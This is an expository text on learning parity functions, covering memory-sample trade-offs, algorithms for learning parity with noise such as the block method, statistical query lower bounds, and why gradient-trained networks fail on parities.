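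Raz (2016), in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, proved that every learner needs either memory of order n² bits or a number of examples exponential in n. For any c below 1/20, there is a positive α such that a learner with cn² bits of memory and at most 2^(αn) examples finds the secret with probability O(2^(−αn)). The learner sees each example once and has unlimited computing time, and the current example does not count towards its memory.

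Steinhardt, Valiant and Wager had conjectured this with a memory of n²/4 bits and 2^(n/4) examples. Raz points out that those constants are too strong. A learner with 2^(n/4) examples can use only the inputs whose last n/4 bits are (nearly) all 0 and solve a smaller system in the remaining 3n/4 unknowns, which takes only 9n²/64 bits of memory. Extra examples can therefore replace some of the memory, but the theorem limits how much.

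The idea of the proof is clearest for a learner that stores only linear equations. At each step, the inputs in its stored equations span a space U, and it can add or discard equations. To find the secret, it must at some point store n/5 independent equations. Fix one memory state with n/5 independent equations, and let W be the span of that state's inputs. To reach that state, the overlap between U and W must grow from dimension 0 to n/5, by at most one dimension per example. It can grow only when the new input lies in the space that U and W span together, which has at most 2n/5 dimensions. A uniformly random input lies in that space with probability at most 2^(−3n/5).

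This unlikely event has to happen n/5 times. Among 2^(n/10) examples there are at most 2^(n²/50) ways to choose when it happens, so the learner reaches the fixed state with probability at most 2^(n²/50) · 2^(−3n²/25) = 2^(−n²/10). A memory of n²/25 bits has only 2^(n²/25) states, so even after summing over all states and steps, the chance of reaching any such state is negligible for large n.

A general learner can remember anything, such as how many labels so far were 1. Raz shows how to imitate it with a learner that stores equations, but this multiplies the number of states by 2 to a power of order n². This reduction is the hard part of the proof, and the constants in the theorem have to account for the added states.

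The theorem applies to a network trained on a stream of new examples, with the weights as its memory, but it does not explain why such training fails. The network that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained at n = 30 had 300 hidden units and more than 9,000 weights, which hold about 300,000 bits at 32 bits each. That is far more than the theorem's threshold of n²/25 bits, which is 36 for n = 30, or the roughly 225 bits that elimination needs.

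Raz also turned the result into an encryption scheme. Two people share an n-bit secret s and mask each bit of a message with the label of a public random input. An eavesdropper with less than n²/25 bits of memory learns almost nothing, however fast their computer is. The protection is modest, since a million-bit key guards only against attackers with less than 5 gigabytes of memory.

Learning sparse secrets takes less memory. Kol, Raz and Tal (2016), in *Time-Space Hardness of Learning Sparse Parities*, proved that for k up to n/2, a learner needs either memory of order nk or a number of examples exponential in k. Search uses more memory than order nk by at most a logarithmic factor, because it stores about k log₂ n examples of n bits each. For k up to n^0.9, they also showed that a learner with memory below order n·k^0.99 needs a number of examples that is at least k raised to a power proportional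 to k. This number exceeds every polynomial in n once k grows faster than log n / log log n, and they showed that this threshold cannot be lowered. For a fixed k such as 3, testing one set at a time takes little memory and polynomially many examples.

Wrong labels raise the memory bound. Garg, Kothari and colleagues proved that it becomes n²/ε, up to a constant, if each label is correct with probability 1/2 + ε. Researchers have since extended such trade-offs to other tasks. *XOR-Functions and Beyond in the Random Query Model* (Garg, Sundaresan and Velusamy, 2026) studies one of these, computing a known function from randomly revealed bits.

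A learner with its data on disk can reread the same examples, a case Raz's theorem does not cover. Lyu, Tal and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning*, proved that any fixed number of passes still requires memory of order n² or exponentially many examples. Their general bound for three passes divides n² by a constant times 10⁵⁴, so it describes how the requirement grows but sets no useful limit for data of realistic size. They also give an algorithm that makes q passes over on the order of qn examples and uses memory of order n²/log q. Halving the memory therefore requires roughly squaring the number of passes.

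## Recovering the rule when some labels are wrong

If one of n independent inputs has a wrong label, elimination finds no contradiction and returns a wrong secret, which mislabels half of all inputs. With more than n examples, contradictions usually appear, but they don't identify the wrong labels. When n = 100 and a tenth of the labels are wrong, a few hundred examples still determine the secret, but the running time of the best known methods for finding it grows almost exponentially with n.

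Learning parity with noise (LPN) is the task of recovering s when each label flips independently with probability η, for some η below 1/2. If the m inputs form the rows of a matrix A, the labels are

b = As + e (mod 2)

where e is an unknown vector of m bits, each equal to 1 with probability η. At η = 1/2 the labels are coin tosses and contain no information. Above 1/2, reversing every label brings the noise rate back below 1/2. *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026) compares LPN with learning with errors (LWE), a problem of the same form in which the arithmetic is modulo a larger number q and the errors are small numbers around 0.

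The model assumes that errors occur at random, regardless of the input. Servedio describes this as relatively benign and contrasts it with two harsher models. In agnostic learning, an adversary can choose which labels are wrong, and under malicious noise, the adversary can also replace some of the inputs.

### Adding labels adds up their errors

Elimination computes each bit of the secret by adding labels, and a sum of labels is correct only if an even number of them are wrong. With labels written as signs, the sum becomes a product, and each label contributes an error factor of −1 if it is wrong and 1 if it is right. This factor averages (1 − η) − η = 1 − 2η, so the product of the factors for t independent labels averages (1 − 2η)^t. This average is the bias of the sum, the probability that it is right minus the probability that it is wrong. The sum is therefore right with probability 1/2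 + (1 − 2η)^t / 2, which Blum and colleagues prove by induction.

| Labels in the sum | Bias at η = 0.01 | Bias at η = 0.1 | Bias at η = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.017 |
| 16 | 0.72 | 0.028 | 0.00028 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.000014 | 8 × 10⁻¹² |

For n = 100, elimination typically adds about 50 labels to get one bit of the secret. In principle, we could repeat the calculation on new examples and take a majority vote. With N votes of bias β, the right answer leads by about Nβ votes, but random fluctuations are on the order of √N. The vote therefore needs at least 1/β² repetitions, or about five billion at η = 0.1.

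### The examples still determine the secret

A noisy label carries 1 − H(η) bits of information, where

H(η) = −η log₂ η − (1 − η) log₂(1 − η)

This is Shannon's formula for a communication channel that flips each bit with probability η. At η = 0.1 a label carries 0.53 bits, so recovering a 100-bit secret requires about 190 examples instead of 100.

Slightly more than n/(1 − H(η)) examples are enough if computing time is unlimited. A wrong secret contradicts each noisy label with probability 1/2, so the chance that it contradicts at most a fraction η of m labels is no more than 2^(−m(1−H(η))). There are fewer than 2ⁿ wrong secrets, so the expected number that fit as well as the true one falls below 1 once m exceeds n/(1 − H(η)).

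In practice we want extra examples in case of bad luck. With n = 100, η = 0.1 and 400 examples, the true secret contradicts about 40 labels, and the chance that it contradicts more than 80 is below one in ten million. The chance that at least one other secret contradicts 80 or fewer is below one in 2,000. The learner does not need to know η in advance, because it can estimate η from the fraction of labels that the best-fitting secret contradicts.

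When η is close to 1/2, the number of examples needed grows as n/(1 − 2η)². For n = 100, it is about 3,400 at η = 0.4 and 350,000 at η = 0.49. Mao (2026), in *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic*, derives the same growth for a related problem by treating each example as one use of a noisy channel.

For a fixed noise rate, the number of examples needed is still proportional to n. In *Finding Correlations in Subquadratic Time, with Applications to Learning Parities and Juntas* (2012), Gregory Valiant observes that noise hardly changes the information needed to solve the problem but seems to change the computation entirely. The obvious method checks every possible secret against the data and keeps the one that contradicts the fewest labels. For n = 100, that means checking about 10³⁰ secrets.

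### Guessing an error-free set

When noise is low, a better method is to pick n linearly independent examples at random, hoping that their labels are all correct, and solve for the secret by elimination. The learner then tests this secret on other examples. At η = 0.1, the true secret agrees with about 90% of the test labels and a wrong one with about 50%. If the learner accepts only secrets that agree with at least 75 of 100 test labels, a given wrong secret passes with probability below one in three million.

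All n labels are correct with probability (1 − η)ⁿ. For n = 100 and η = 0.1, this is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. A laptop can run 38,000 eliminations with 100 unknowns in seconds. For n = 1,000, the probability is about 10⁻⁴⁶, so repeated attempts are impractical. The table gives the average number of attempts.

| Noise rate η | n = 100 | n = 300 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 20 | 23,000 |
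| 0.05 | 170 | 4.8 × 10⁶ | 1.9 × 10²² |
| 0.1 | 38,000 | 5.3 × 10¹³ | 5.7 × 10⁴⁵ |
| 0.2 | 4.9 × 10⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 8 × 10⁹⁶ |

These figures apply when every attempt uses new examples. With a fixed data set of 400 examples, 40 of them mislabeled, a random choice of 100 contains no errors only about once in 200,000 attempts. The method is still practical at this size and is the first thing to try on a small or nearly clean data set.

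For small η, the number of attempts is about e^(ηn). This is polynomial in n if η shrinks as fast as (log n)/n, which means about log n of every n labels are wrong. Mao gives e^(Θ(ηn)) as the best known running time for η well below 1/log n. At higher noise rates, a method that adds fewer labels is faster.

### Adding pairs that agree on a block

Blum and colleagues found a way to produce simple equations from short sums, but it needs a huge number of examples. They divide the n positions into blocks and look for pairs of inputs that agree on an entire block. Adding such a pair turns the whole block into zeros, whereas elimination removes only one position per addition. With blocks of two bits, for instance, the inputs 10 11 01 and 01 10 01 agree on the last block, so their sum is 11 01 00.

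For n = 100 and η = 0.1, five blocks of 20 positions work well:

1. Collect 5 × 2²⁰ examples, about 5.2 million. They take up 66 megabytes.
2. Group the examples by their last block, which has 2²⁰ possible values. In each group, pick one example at random, add it to all the others (labels included), and discard it. This loses at most 2²⁰ examples, and the last block of every remaining input is now zero.
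3. Do the same with the fourth block, then the third, then the second.
4. At least 2²⁰ inputs, about a million, are left after these four rounds, with ones only in the first 20 positions. Each is a sum of at most 16 original examples, because every round at most doubles the number.
5. Try all 2²⁰ possible values for the first 20 bits of the secret, and keep the one that agrees with the most labels.

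The remaining bias is 0.8¹⁶, or about 0.028, so the correct value matches about 51.4% of the labels. Among a million labels, that is about 14,800 more than half. The count for a wrong value typically differs from half by about 500, and the highest count among a million wrong values exceeds half by about 2,500, so the correct value is easy to identify. A fast Walsh–Hadamard transform, the counterpart of the fast Fourier transform for bits, computes all million counts with about 21 million additions. Once the learner has found 20 bits of the secret, it can cancel their contribution to the original labels and continue with the other 80.

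Sums from the same run share some original labels, so their errors are not independent, and the estimate in the last paragraph is only approximate. Blum and colleagues keep the errors independent in their proof by using new examples for each vote on a bit. To get a vote on s₁, they look in the final list for the input with a single 1 in position 1, which is there with probability about 63%, and take the sum of its labels. They shift the positions cyclically to find the other bits. This method requires tens of thousands of votes per bit and millions of examples per vote.

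At η = 0.1, guessing an error-free set of 100 is about as fast as the block method and needs only a few hundred examples. At η = 0.2, guessing takes five billion eliminations on average, so the block method is better. Five blocks would leave a bias of only 0.00028, which requires about a billion sums in the last step. With four blocks of 25, each sum has at most eight labels, so the bias is 0.017. The initial list has 134 million examples and fits in two gigabytes.

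### The general cost

If the n positions are split into a blocks of b = n/a positions each, the list needs about a · 2^b examples. Each final sum combines 2^(a−1) labels, so its bias is (1 − 2η)^(2^(a−1)), and detecting that bias takes about (1 − 2η)^(−2^a) votes. Using more blocks shortens the list but weakens the bias very quickly.

Blum and colleagues choose a = ½ log₂ n. Then 2^a = √n, so the number of votes is only 2^(O(√n)) for a fixed η. The blocks have 2n/log₂ n positions, and the size of the list dominates the cost, giving

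2^(O(n/log n))

for both the running time and the number of examples. The choice of a cannot improve this by more than a constant factor in the exponent. If a reaches log₂ n, the number of votes is exponential in n, so a must stay below about log₂ n and each block must have at least about n/log₂ n positions.

The improvement over exponential time is small. For n = 1,000 and η = 0.1, the best choice is eight blocks of 125, which requires a list of about 2¹²⁸ examples. Guessing an error-free set takes about 2¹⁵² attempts, which is also infeasible.

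The method runs in time polynomial in n when the learner knows that the secret's ones all lie among the first c log n log log n positions, for a constant c, because this number then replaces n in the formula. Blum and colleagues used this case to show that some rules are learnable from noisy examples but not in the statistical query model, where the learner gets only approximate averages.

They also extended the method to inputs from any distribution. The learner processes examples one at a time and stores at most 2^b − 1 rows for each block, one per nonzero value. It uses the stored rows to cancel each new input one block at a time, as in elimination. If some block has no matching row, it answers "I don't know" and stores what is left of the example. With high probability all its other answers are correct, and it says "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

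Much shorter sums exist, but nobody knows how to find them quickly. Among 2^(√n) random examples, there are so many sets of about √n examples that some almost certainly add up to any given input. A sum of √n labels has a bias of (1 − 2η)^(√n), so 2^(O(√n)) votes would be enough to detect it. Blum and colleagues point out that an efficient way to find sums within a constant factor of the shortest would therefore reduce the total time to 2^(O(√n)).

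### Learning from fewer examples, or from chosen ones

The number of examples the block method needs is often a bigger obstacle than its running time. Vadim Lyubashevsky showed in 2005 that n^(1+ε) examples are enough, for any fixed ε above 0, if the running time may rise to 2^(O(n/log log n)).

We can build the long list of examples from a short one. From n^(1+ε) examples we can form more than 2ⁿ different sums of about n/(ε log₂ n) examples each, and the resulting inputs are almost uniformly random. Their labels are extremely noisy, because each already combines the errors of many examples. The block method can therefore run far fewer rounds before the bias disappears, with about ½ log₂ log₂ n blocks instead of ½ log₂ n. This makes each block longer, at about 2n/log₂ log₂ n positions, which explains the higher running time.

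A learner that can choose its inputs avoids the problem. O'Donnell's procedure for extracting a secret from an imperfect model also works on noisy labels. At η = 0.1, the labels of two inputs that differ only in bit i sum to sᵢ modulo 2 with probability 0.82. A majority vote over 41 such pairs for each position recovers all 100 bits with probability above 99%, using 8,200 queries and almost no computation.

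### Secrets with few ones

If the secret has only k ones, the learner can test every set of k positions and keep the one that agrees best with the labels. There are C(n,k) sets, and identifying the right one takes about log₂ C(n,k)/(1 − H(η)) examples plus a margin. For n = 1,000, k = 3 and η = 0.1, that is 51 examples before the margin, and the search takes only seconds.

With clean labels, pairing half-size sets reduces the search to about n^(k/2) sets, because the learner can look up an exact match in a table. With noisy labels, the two column sums that belong together differ in about a fraction η of their entries, so the learner has to find a near match among a huge number of columns.

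Valiant found a faster way to detect such faint agreement. For any noise rate η below 1/2, the algorithm finds the set in time below n^(0.8k) times a polynomial in 1/(1 − 2η). It uses inputs with slightly more zeros than ones. If 0 is written as +1 and 1 as −1, each bit of these inputs averages about 1/√n, and a parity of k/3 bits averages roughly n^(−k/6).

We then multiply the label by the parities of two other sets of k/3 positions. If both sets lie inside S and don't overlap, their bits cancel and leave the parity of the remaining k/3 positions of S, which has this small positive average. About n^(k/3) examples are enough to detect that average. Multiplying two matrices with about n^(k/3) rows and columns tests all pairs of sets at once.

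Multiplying two N × N matrices takes time N^ω, so the total time is n^(ωk/3). The best known methods have ω below 2.4, but their constants are far too large for practical use. Strassen's algorithm, the fast method that programs use, gives about n^(0.94k). The school method has ω = 3, which gives n^k, so the saving depends entirely on fast matrix multiplication.

*Learning Sparse Parity with Noise in Linear Samples* (Chen, Shu and Zhou, 2024) does better at low noise by combining two ideas that already appeared separately. The learner picks a random subset of positions and a random subset of examples, runs elimination on those examples using only the chosen positions, and tests the result. An attempt can succeed when the positions include all of S and the chosen examples are all labeled correctly.

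A random subset of k/η positions contains S with probability about (k/(ηn))^k. Solving for these k/η unknowns takes k/η correct labels, which the learner draws with probability about e^(−k). The expected number of attempts is therefore O(ηn/k)^k. For n = 1,000, k = 10 and η = 0.1, the learner keeps 100 positions and needs about 6 × 10¹⁴ attempts. This is still a very large computation, but exhaustive search would test 2.6 × 10²³ sets, and drawing 1,000 examples with all labels correct would take 10⁴⁶ attempts.

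Earlier algorithms took at least (n/k)^(k/2) steps even when the noise was low. Comparing the formulas shows that the new method is faster when η is below about √(k/n). It also needs only O(k/η + k log(n/k)) examples. *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise* (2025), a later version of the work, emphasizes that the algorithms are easy to implement, use no fast matrix multiplication and run in polynomial memory.

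Algorithms for sparse noisy parity can also help learn other rules. A rule that depends on only k bits correlates with at least one parity of those bits, so its labels look like very noisy labels of that parity. *BKW Meets Fourier* (Dachman-Soled, Gong and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm that tolerates noise rates approaching 1/2 and uses it to learn such rules, as well as ORs of ANDs, faster in some ranges of size.

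### Inputs with few ones

"Sparse LPN" usually refers to a different problem, in which every input has few ones but the secret may have many. Each example then gives information about only a few bits of s. This problem is also called noisy k-XOR, where k is the number of ones in each input. Because k is the size of S here, this section uses w for the number of ones. The two problems are easy to tell apart in practice because anyone can count the ones in the inputs, while the size of the secret is unknown until someone finds it.

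Inputs can repeat when each has few ones. There are about n^w/w! inputs with w ones, so by the birthday paradox, repeats begin to appear among roughly n^(w/2) examples. Two examples with the same input give two independent readings of its label, and the sum of two overlapping inputs can have fewer ones than either. Mao explains that algorithms combine these readings to strengthen the signal.

In April 2026 Mao gave an algorithm that recovers the secret in time n^(D+O(1)) from

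m ≥ C · n^(w/2) / (D^(w/2−1) · (1 − 2η)²)

examples, where C depends only on w. The parameter D exchanges time for data. With w = 4, doubling D halves the number of examples and roughly squares the running time, within the range of D that the theorem covers. When w is even, the algorithm recovers s only up to flipping all its bits, because flipping them changes each label's sum by w, an even number.

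The main advance is that the method needs far fewer examples when noise is heavy. The number of examples grows as (1 − 2η)^(−2), where η is the noise rate, compared with (1 − 2η)^(−11) for the best previous recovery algorithm. At η = 0.45, the factor is 100 for the new method and 10¹¹ for the previous one.

Mao also proved that no polynomial of degree D in the labels can distinguish the data from random labels with substantially fewer examples. Researchers often take such a result as a sign that no algorithm running in time around n^D can do so either, but this is a heuristic, and Mao notes an exception to it at very low noise. For w = 5 and η = n^(−0.7), an algorithm by Chen and colleagues uses about n^1.8 examples and runs in time around e^(n^0.1).

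### An unproven assumption that cryptographers use

According to Servedio's November 2025 survey, the best known running time for dense secrets at a constant noise rate is still 2^(O(n/log n)), and most researchers believe no polynomial-time algorithm exists. The problem is closely related to decoding random linear codes, where s is the message, As is its encoding, and b is the corrupted encoding received. Decades of failed attempts on these problems support the belief, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, since a polynomial-time algorithm for all NP problems would solve LPN as well.

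Cryptographers use this difficulty to protect messages. In Raz's encryption scheme, which masks messages with correct labels, an eavesdropper who has enough memory and learns part of a message can find the secret s by Gaussian elimination. If the sender masks with noisy labels instead, the eavesdropper has to solve LPN. The sender encodes the message with an error-correcting code before masking it. The receiver, who knows s, subtracts the true labels and uses the code to correct the few remaining errors.

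Cryptographers have also used LPN to build public-key encryption, in which the sender and receiver share no secret beforehand. In *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) call the hardness of LPN a foundational assumption in cryptography, and write that a central question is whether it follows from the difficulty of the hardest instances of some problem. Cryptographers have such a result for LWE. A similar result for LPN would rule out the possibility that random instances are easy and only rare ones are hard.

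The amount of noise needed to make LPN hard is also conjectural. According to Mao, researchers widely expect LPN to be hard at noise rates as low as about 1/√n, and some conjecture that it remains hard at O((log² n)/n). At the lower rate, guessing an error-free set of examples takes about n^(O(log n)) attempts, which is only slightly more than polynomial, so if the conjecture is true, no algorithm can be much faster than guessing.

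*A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) and *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) report that in October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic found algorithms that solve 3-SAT, a standard satisfiability problem, in 2^(o(n)) time, where n is the number of variables. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Han, Gao and Hu, 2026) gives a faster algorithm for some versions of LWE, a lattice problem, and *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026) describes a quantum attack on structured lattices. None of these results gives a new running time for LPN.

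## Judging whether gradient training can find the rule

Learners usually handle wrong labels by averaging over many examples. If each label flips with probability η, its correlation with any function of the input is multiplied by 1 − 2η, so a learner that knows η can divide by this factor to recover the true correlation. This works for almost every kind of rule, but a learner can get almost no information about a parity from averages. The gradient of a loss is also an average, so gradient training of neural networks has the same limitation.

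### Learning from averages alone

Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query (SQ) model as a general way to design learning methods that tolerate label noise. In this model the learner never sees an example. It submits a function q(x, y) of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and a tolerance τ. It receives a number v that satisfies

|v − E[q(x, y)]| ≤ τ

where E is the average over all inputs, each with its correct label. Any v in this range is a valid reply, including the least helpful one.

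A query might be for the average of x₃ times the label, or for the fraction of examples with x₁ = x₂ and label 1. Blum and colleagues note that averaging q over roughly 1/τ² random examples gives a valid reply with high probability, so a tolerance of τ = 0.001 corresponds to about a million examples. An SQ method is efficient if each query is quick to compute and both the number of queries and 1/τ grow at most polynomially with n.

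Kearns proved that any class of rules with an efficient statistical query (SQ) learner can be learned efficiently from noisy labels, at any noise rate below 1/2. According to Servedio, many known PAC learning algorithms have a version that uses only statistical queries. Kearns also proved that parity functions have no efficient SQ learner, even though Gaussian elimination learns them quickly from correctly labeled examples.

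### How little one query reveals

With labels written as signs, the label of x is y = χ_S(x), and every query splits into two parts:

q(x, y) = ½[q(x, 1) + q(x, −1)] + y · ½[q(x, 1) − q(x, −1)]

The first part does not involve the label, so when the inputs are uniform, the learner can compute its average without any data. All the information about S comes from the second part, which has the form y·g(x), where g takes values between −1 and 1. The average of y·g(x) is the correlation between g and the label. The survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) uses the same split, and *Computational Complexity in Property Testing* (2025) also reduces general queries to correlations when the input distribution is known.

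The lower bound follows in five steps. Let c_T be the correlation of g with the parity over the set T.

1. Two different parities have correlation 0, and each parity has correlation 1 with itself.
2. Subtract c_T·χ_T from g for every set T. The average square of what remains cannot be negative. Expanding it with step 1 gives E[g²] − 2Σc_T² + Σc_T², so Σc_T² is at most E[g²].
3. Since g lies between −1 and 1, E[g²] is at most 1. The squared correlations of g with all 2ⁿ parities therefore add up to at most 1.
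4. Each T whose correlation exceeds τ in size uses up more than τ² of that total, so there are fewer than 1/τ² such sets.
5. For every other secret, 0 is a valid reply to the query. A learner that has received only zeros has learned nothing that separates these secrets from one another, and its next query is the same for all of them. After N queries, fewer than N/τ² secrets could have produced a different reply.

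Finding the secret in every case therefore takes about 2ⁿτ² queries. For n = 100 and τ = 10⁻⁶, that is about 10¹⁸ queries, or 40 years at a billion per second. Choosing queries at random does not help. If the secret is chosen at random, the probability that any of the first million queries at this tolerance gets a nonzero reply is below one in a trillion.

| Input bits n | Queries at τ = 10⁻² | Queries at τ = 10⁻³ | Queries at τ = 10⁻⁶ |
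|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 105 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 107,000 | 1,070 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 1,100 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |

The bound is too weak to rule out success for short inputs and tight tolerances. At loose tolerances, it is close to the number of queries actually needed. A learner can ask for the label's correlation with each parity in turn, at a tolerance just below 1/2, and stop when the reply is above 1/2. This takes at most 2ⁿ queries, and the bound is about a quarter of that.

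The task is no easier if the learner only has to predict well. A predictor that is right on 51% of inputs has correlation 0.02 with the true parity, and by step 3, no predictor can have a correlation that high with more than 2,500 parities. So if all the replies were 0, the learner's predictor is right on less than 51% of inputs for all but at most 2,500 of the remaining secrets.

Avrim Blum and co-authors (1994) generalized this argument. They defined the statistical query dimension of a class of rules as the largest d for which the class contains d rules whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/d³ in size. For a learner to predict even slightly better than chance (with error below 1/2 − 1/d³), either the number of queries or 1/τ must be at least ½d^(1/3). For parities on 100 bits, d is 2¹⁰⁰ and this threshold is about 5 billion. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* gives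 a lower bound of (dτ² − 1)/2 queries, about half the direct count above. For k-sparse parities, d is at least C(n,k), which for small k is small enough that training can succeed, as a later section describes.

Servedio points out that lower bounds in the SQ model are unconditional, meaning they do not depend on P ≠ NP or any other unproven assumption. Learning parity with noise, by contrast, is only believed to be hard. However, the SQ bounds apply only to learners that work from averages.

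### Why elimination escapes the bound

Answering one query at tolerance 10⁻⁶ takes about a trillion examples, and for n = 100 the reply may rule out at most a trillion of the 10³⁰ possible secrets. A single example, used as an equation, rules out half of them. Gaussian elimination keeps the equations separate and combines them exactly, so about 120 examples almost always determine the secret.

Elimination is also sensitive to a single label. With 120 examples, changing one label usually makes the equations contradictory, even though it moves the average of any query by at most 2/120. A learner that tolerates errors of τ in its averages cannot depend on a single label in this way.

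A method can tolerate noise without relying on averages. Blum and colleagues gave the first example, mentioned in the previous section. The block method can use noisy labels to learn, in polynomial time, parities whose secrets have ones only among the first c log n log log n positions. Statistical queries cannot learn these parities efficiently, because they are all uncorrelated and their number grows faster than any polynomial in n.

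For example, when n = 65,536 and c = 1, only the first 64 positions can matter, which leaves 2⁶⁴ possible secrets. An SQ learner with a tolerance of 0.001 then needs about 18 trillion queries. At a noise rate of 0.1, the block method can divide the 64 positions into four blocks of 16 and start with 262,144 examples. After three rounds, at least 65,536 sums remain. Each sum combines at most eight examples and has ones only in the first block. The correct value for the first 16 bits of the secret matches about 58% of the sums' labels, compared with about half for a wrong value, and a laptop can do the whole calculation in under a second.

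Blum and colleagues also considered queries about small groups of examples, such as the probability that two random inputs have an even dot product and the same label. They proved that groups of up to about log n examples do not help much, because any class learnable from such queries can also be learned slightly better than chance from ordinary queries. The block method uses groups of about this size, but it searches a long list for examples whose inputs cancel. In the 64-position case, eight random inputs cancel in all of the last three blocks with probability 2⁻⁴⁸, so almost none of the groups in an average over random groups of eight are useful.

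### What a gradient reveals about the secret

Suppose we train a network N with the squared loss, halved to ½(N(x) − y)² for convenience. Let gⱼ(x) be the rate at which the output N(x) changes with weight j. The slope of the average loss for that weight is

E[N(x)·gⱼ(x)] − E[y·gⱼ(x)]

The first term depends only on the network and the inputs, so it is the same for every secret. The second term is a correlation with the label. Zhao scales gⱼ to lie between −1 and 1, then uses this decomposition to treat each component of the gradient as one statistical query. For a network with a million weights, each training step involves a million such queries, but they are all subject to the same limit.

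Because y takes only two values, the split used for general queries also works for the hinge loss, giving one term that does not involve the label and one correlation with the label. The separation is less direct here because the slope of the hinge loss depends on whether y·N(x) is below 1.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used this to bound how much the gradient can vary from one secret to another. By step 2 of the proof above, the squared correlations of gⱼ with all 2ⁿ parities add up to at most E[gⱼ²]. If the secret is uniformly random, the average squared correlation between gⱼ and the label is therefore at most E[gⱼ²]/2ⁿ. Adding this up over all the weights gives

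Var ≤ G²/2ⁿ

where Var is the average squared distance between the gradient for a random secret and the mean gradient over all secrets, and G² is the sum of E[gⱼ²] over all weights. The typical distance is therefore at most G/2^(n/2). For n = 100, this is about 10⁻¹⁵ times G.

The bound holds for a network of any depth or architecture, as long as its output is differentiable in its weights. G grows slowly with the number of weights. If each weight has about the same influence on the output, quadrupling the number of weights doubles G, which offsets only two more input bits.

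Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried inputs of 5, 10 and 30 bits for 50,000 training iterations in the experiment described earlier, and accuracy fell to chance around n = 30. The factor 2^(−n/2) in the bound is 0.18 for 5 bits, 0.03 for 10 bits and 0.00003 for 30 bits, so the results fit the theory.

In another experiment, each input bit was an image of a line that sloped up or down, and the label was the parity of the slopes in a set of k images. Training on the final label alone worked for one or two images but failed completely for three. In a simplified version of this task, where each item has d random numbers instead of pixels, Var is provably at most G² times a constant multiple of (k log d/d)^(k/2). For images of 28 by 28 pixels, the information about the rule therefore shrinks much faster with each extra image than with each extra bit in the original problem.

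### Comparing the signal with sampling noise

These bounds apply to the average over all possible inputs, but SGD estimates that average from a batch of B examples. The sampling error in the label term is about G/√B, while the part that depends on the secret is at most about G/2^(n/2). For the error to shrink to that size, B must be about 2ⁿ. Network size doesn't affect this comparison, because G multiplies both quantities.

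| Input bits n | Signal divided by G | Batch size at which noise equals signal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.18 | 32 |
| 10 | 0.031 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 0.00098 | 1 million |
| 30 | 0.000031 | 1.1 billion |
| 50 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

For n = 30 and a batch of 1,024 examples, the signal is about a thousandth of the noise. A long run can average out some of the noise if the weights barely move between steps. But 50,000 batches of this size contain only 51 million examples, about a twentieth of the billion needed.

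Even averaging over all 2ⁿ inputs would not help once n is above 48, because the relative rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic, about 2⁻²⁴, would exceed the signal.

We can judge a planned training run on dense parities by comparing 2ⁿ with the total number of examples the run will process. If 2ⁿ is far larger, the averages in the run cannot reveal the secret. If 2ⁿ is smaller, training may still fail for other reasons.

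A network can also fail when it has plenty of examples for elimination. Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, drew images of 13 by 13 squares, each colored black or white at random, and labeled each image by whether its number of black squares was even or odd. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 units on 1,000 images. It learned to label the training images correctly, but did no better than chance on another 1,000. With 169 input bits, elimination needs about 190 examples to be almost certain of finding the rule.

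In this experiment the rule was the parity of all the squares, not of a hidden subset. Abbe and Sandon expect the same failure when the rule is the parity of a random half of the squares. The network starts from independent random weights, so no set of squares is easier for it than any other set of the same size.

### From one gradient to a whole training run

The extended version of *Failures of Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, 2017) argues that the tiny signal in each gradient does not build up over training unless the number of steps is exponential in n. The argument assumes that each gradient arrives with a small error, far below the precision of practical computers. At the starting weights, the gradients for almost all secrets are so close together that, with this error, the training method may receive the same vector for all of them. The first update is then the same for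 all these secrets, so the second gradient is computed at the same weights, and the same reasoning applies again.

This argument fails for at most a proportion TG²/(2ⁿt²) of secrets, where T is the number of steps and t is the error in each gradient. With n = 100, a million steps, G = 1,000 throughout and t = 10⁻⁶, that proportion is below one in a million. For all other secrets, training ends with the same weights, which can predict at most a few parities well.

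Adding a little random noise to every update leads to a similar conclusion. Zhao explains that if two updates are a distance D apart and each has Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every weight, the resulting distributions differ by at most D/(2σ) in total variation, so no test can tell them apart with a greater advantage than that. With the figures above and a step size of 0.1, D is typically about 10⁻¹³. If σ is 0.00001, the total difference between a million-step run and one that ignores the labels is below 1% on average, so the run is nearly independent of the secret.

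Abbe and Sandon proved that exponentially small noise in gradient descent is enough to make it fail on random parities. They stress that this differs from noise in the labels, where the same amount would have no practical effect and elimination would still recover the secret.

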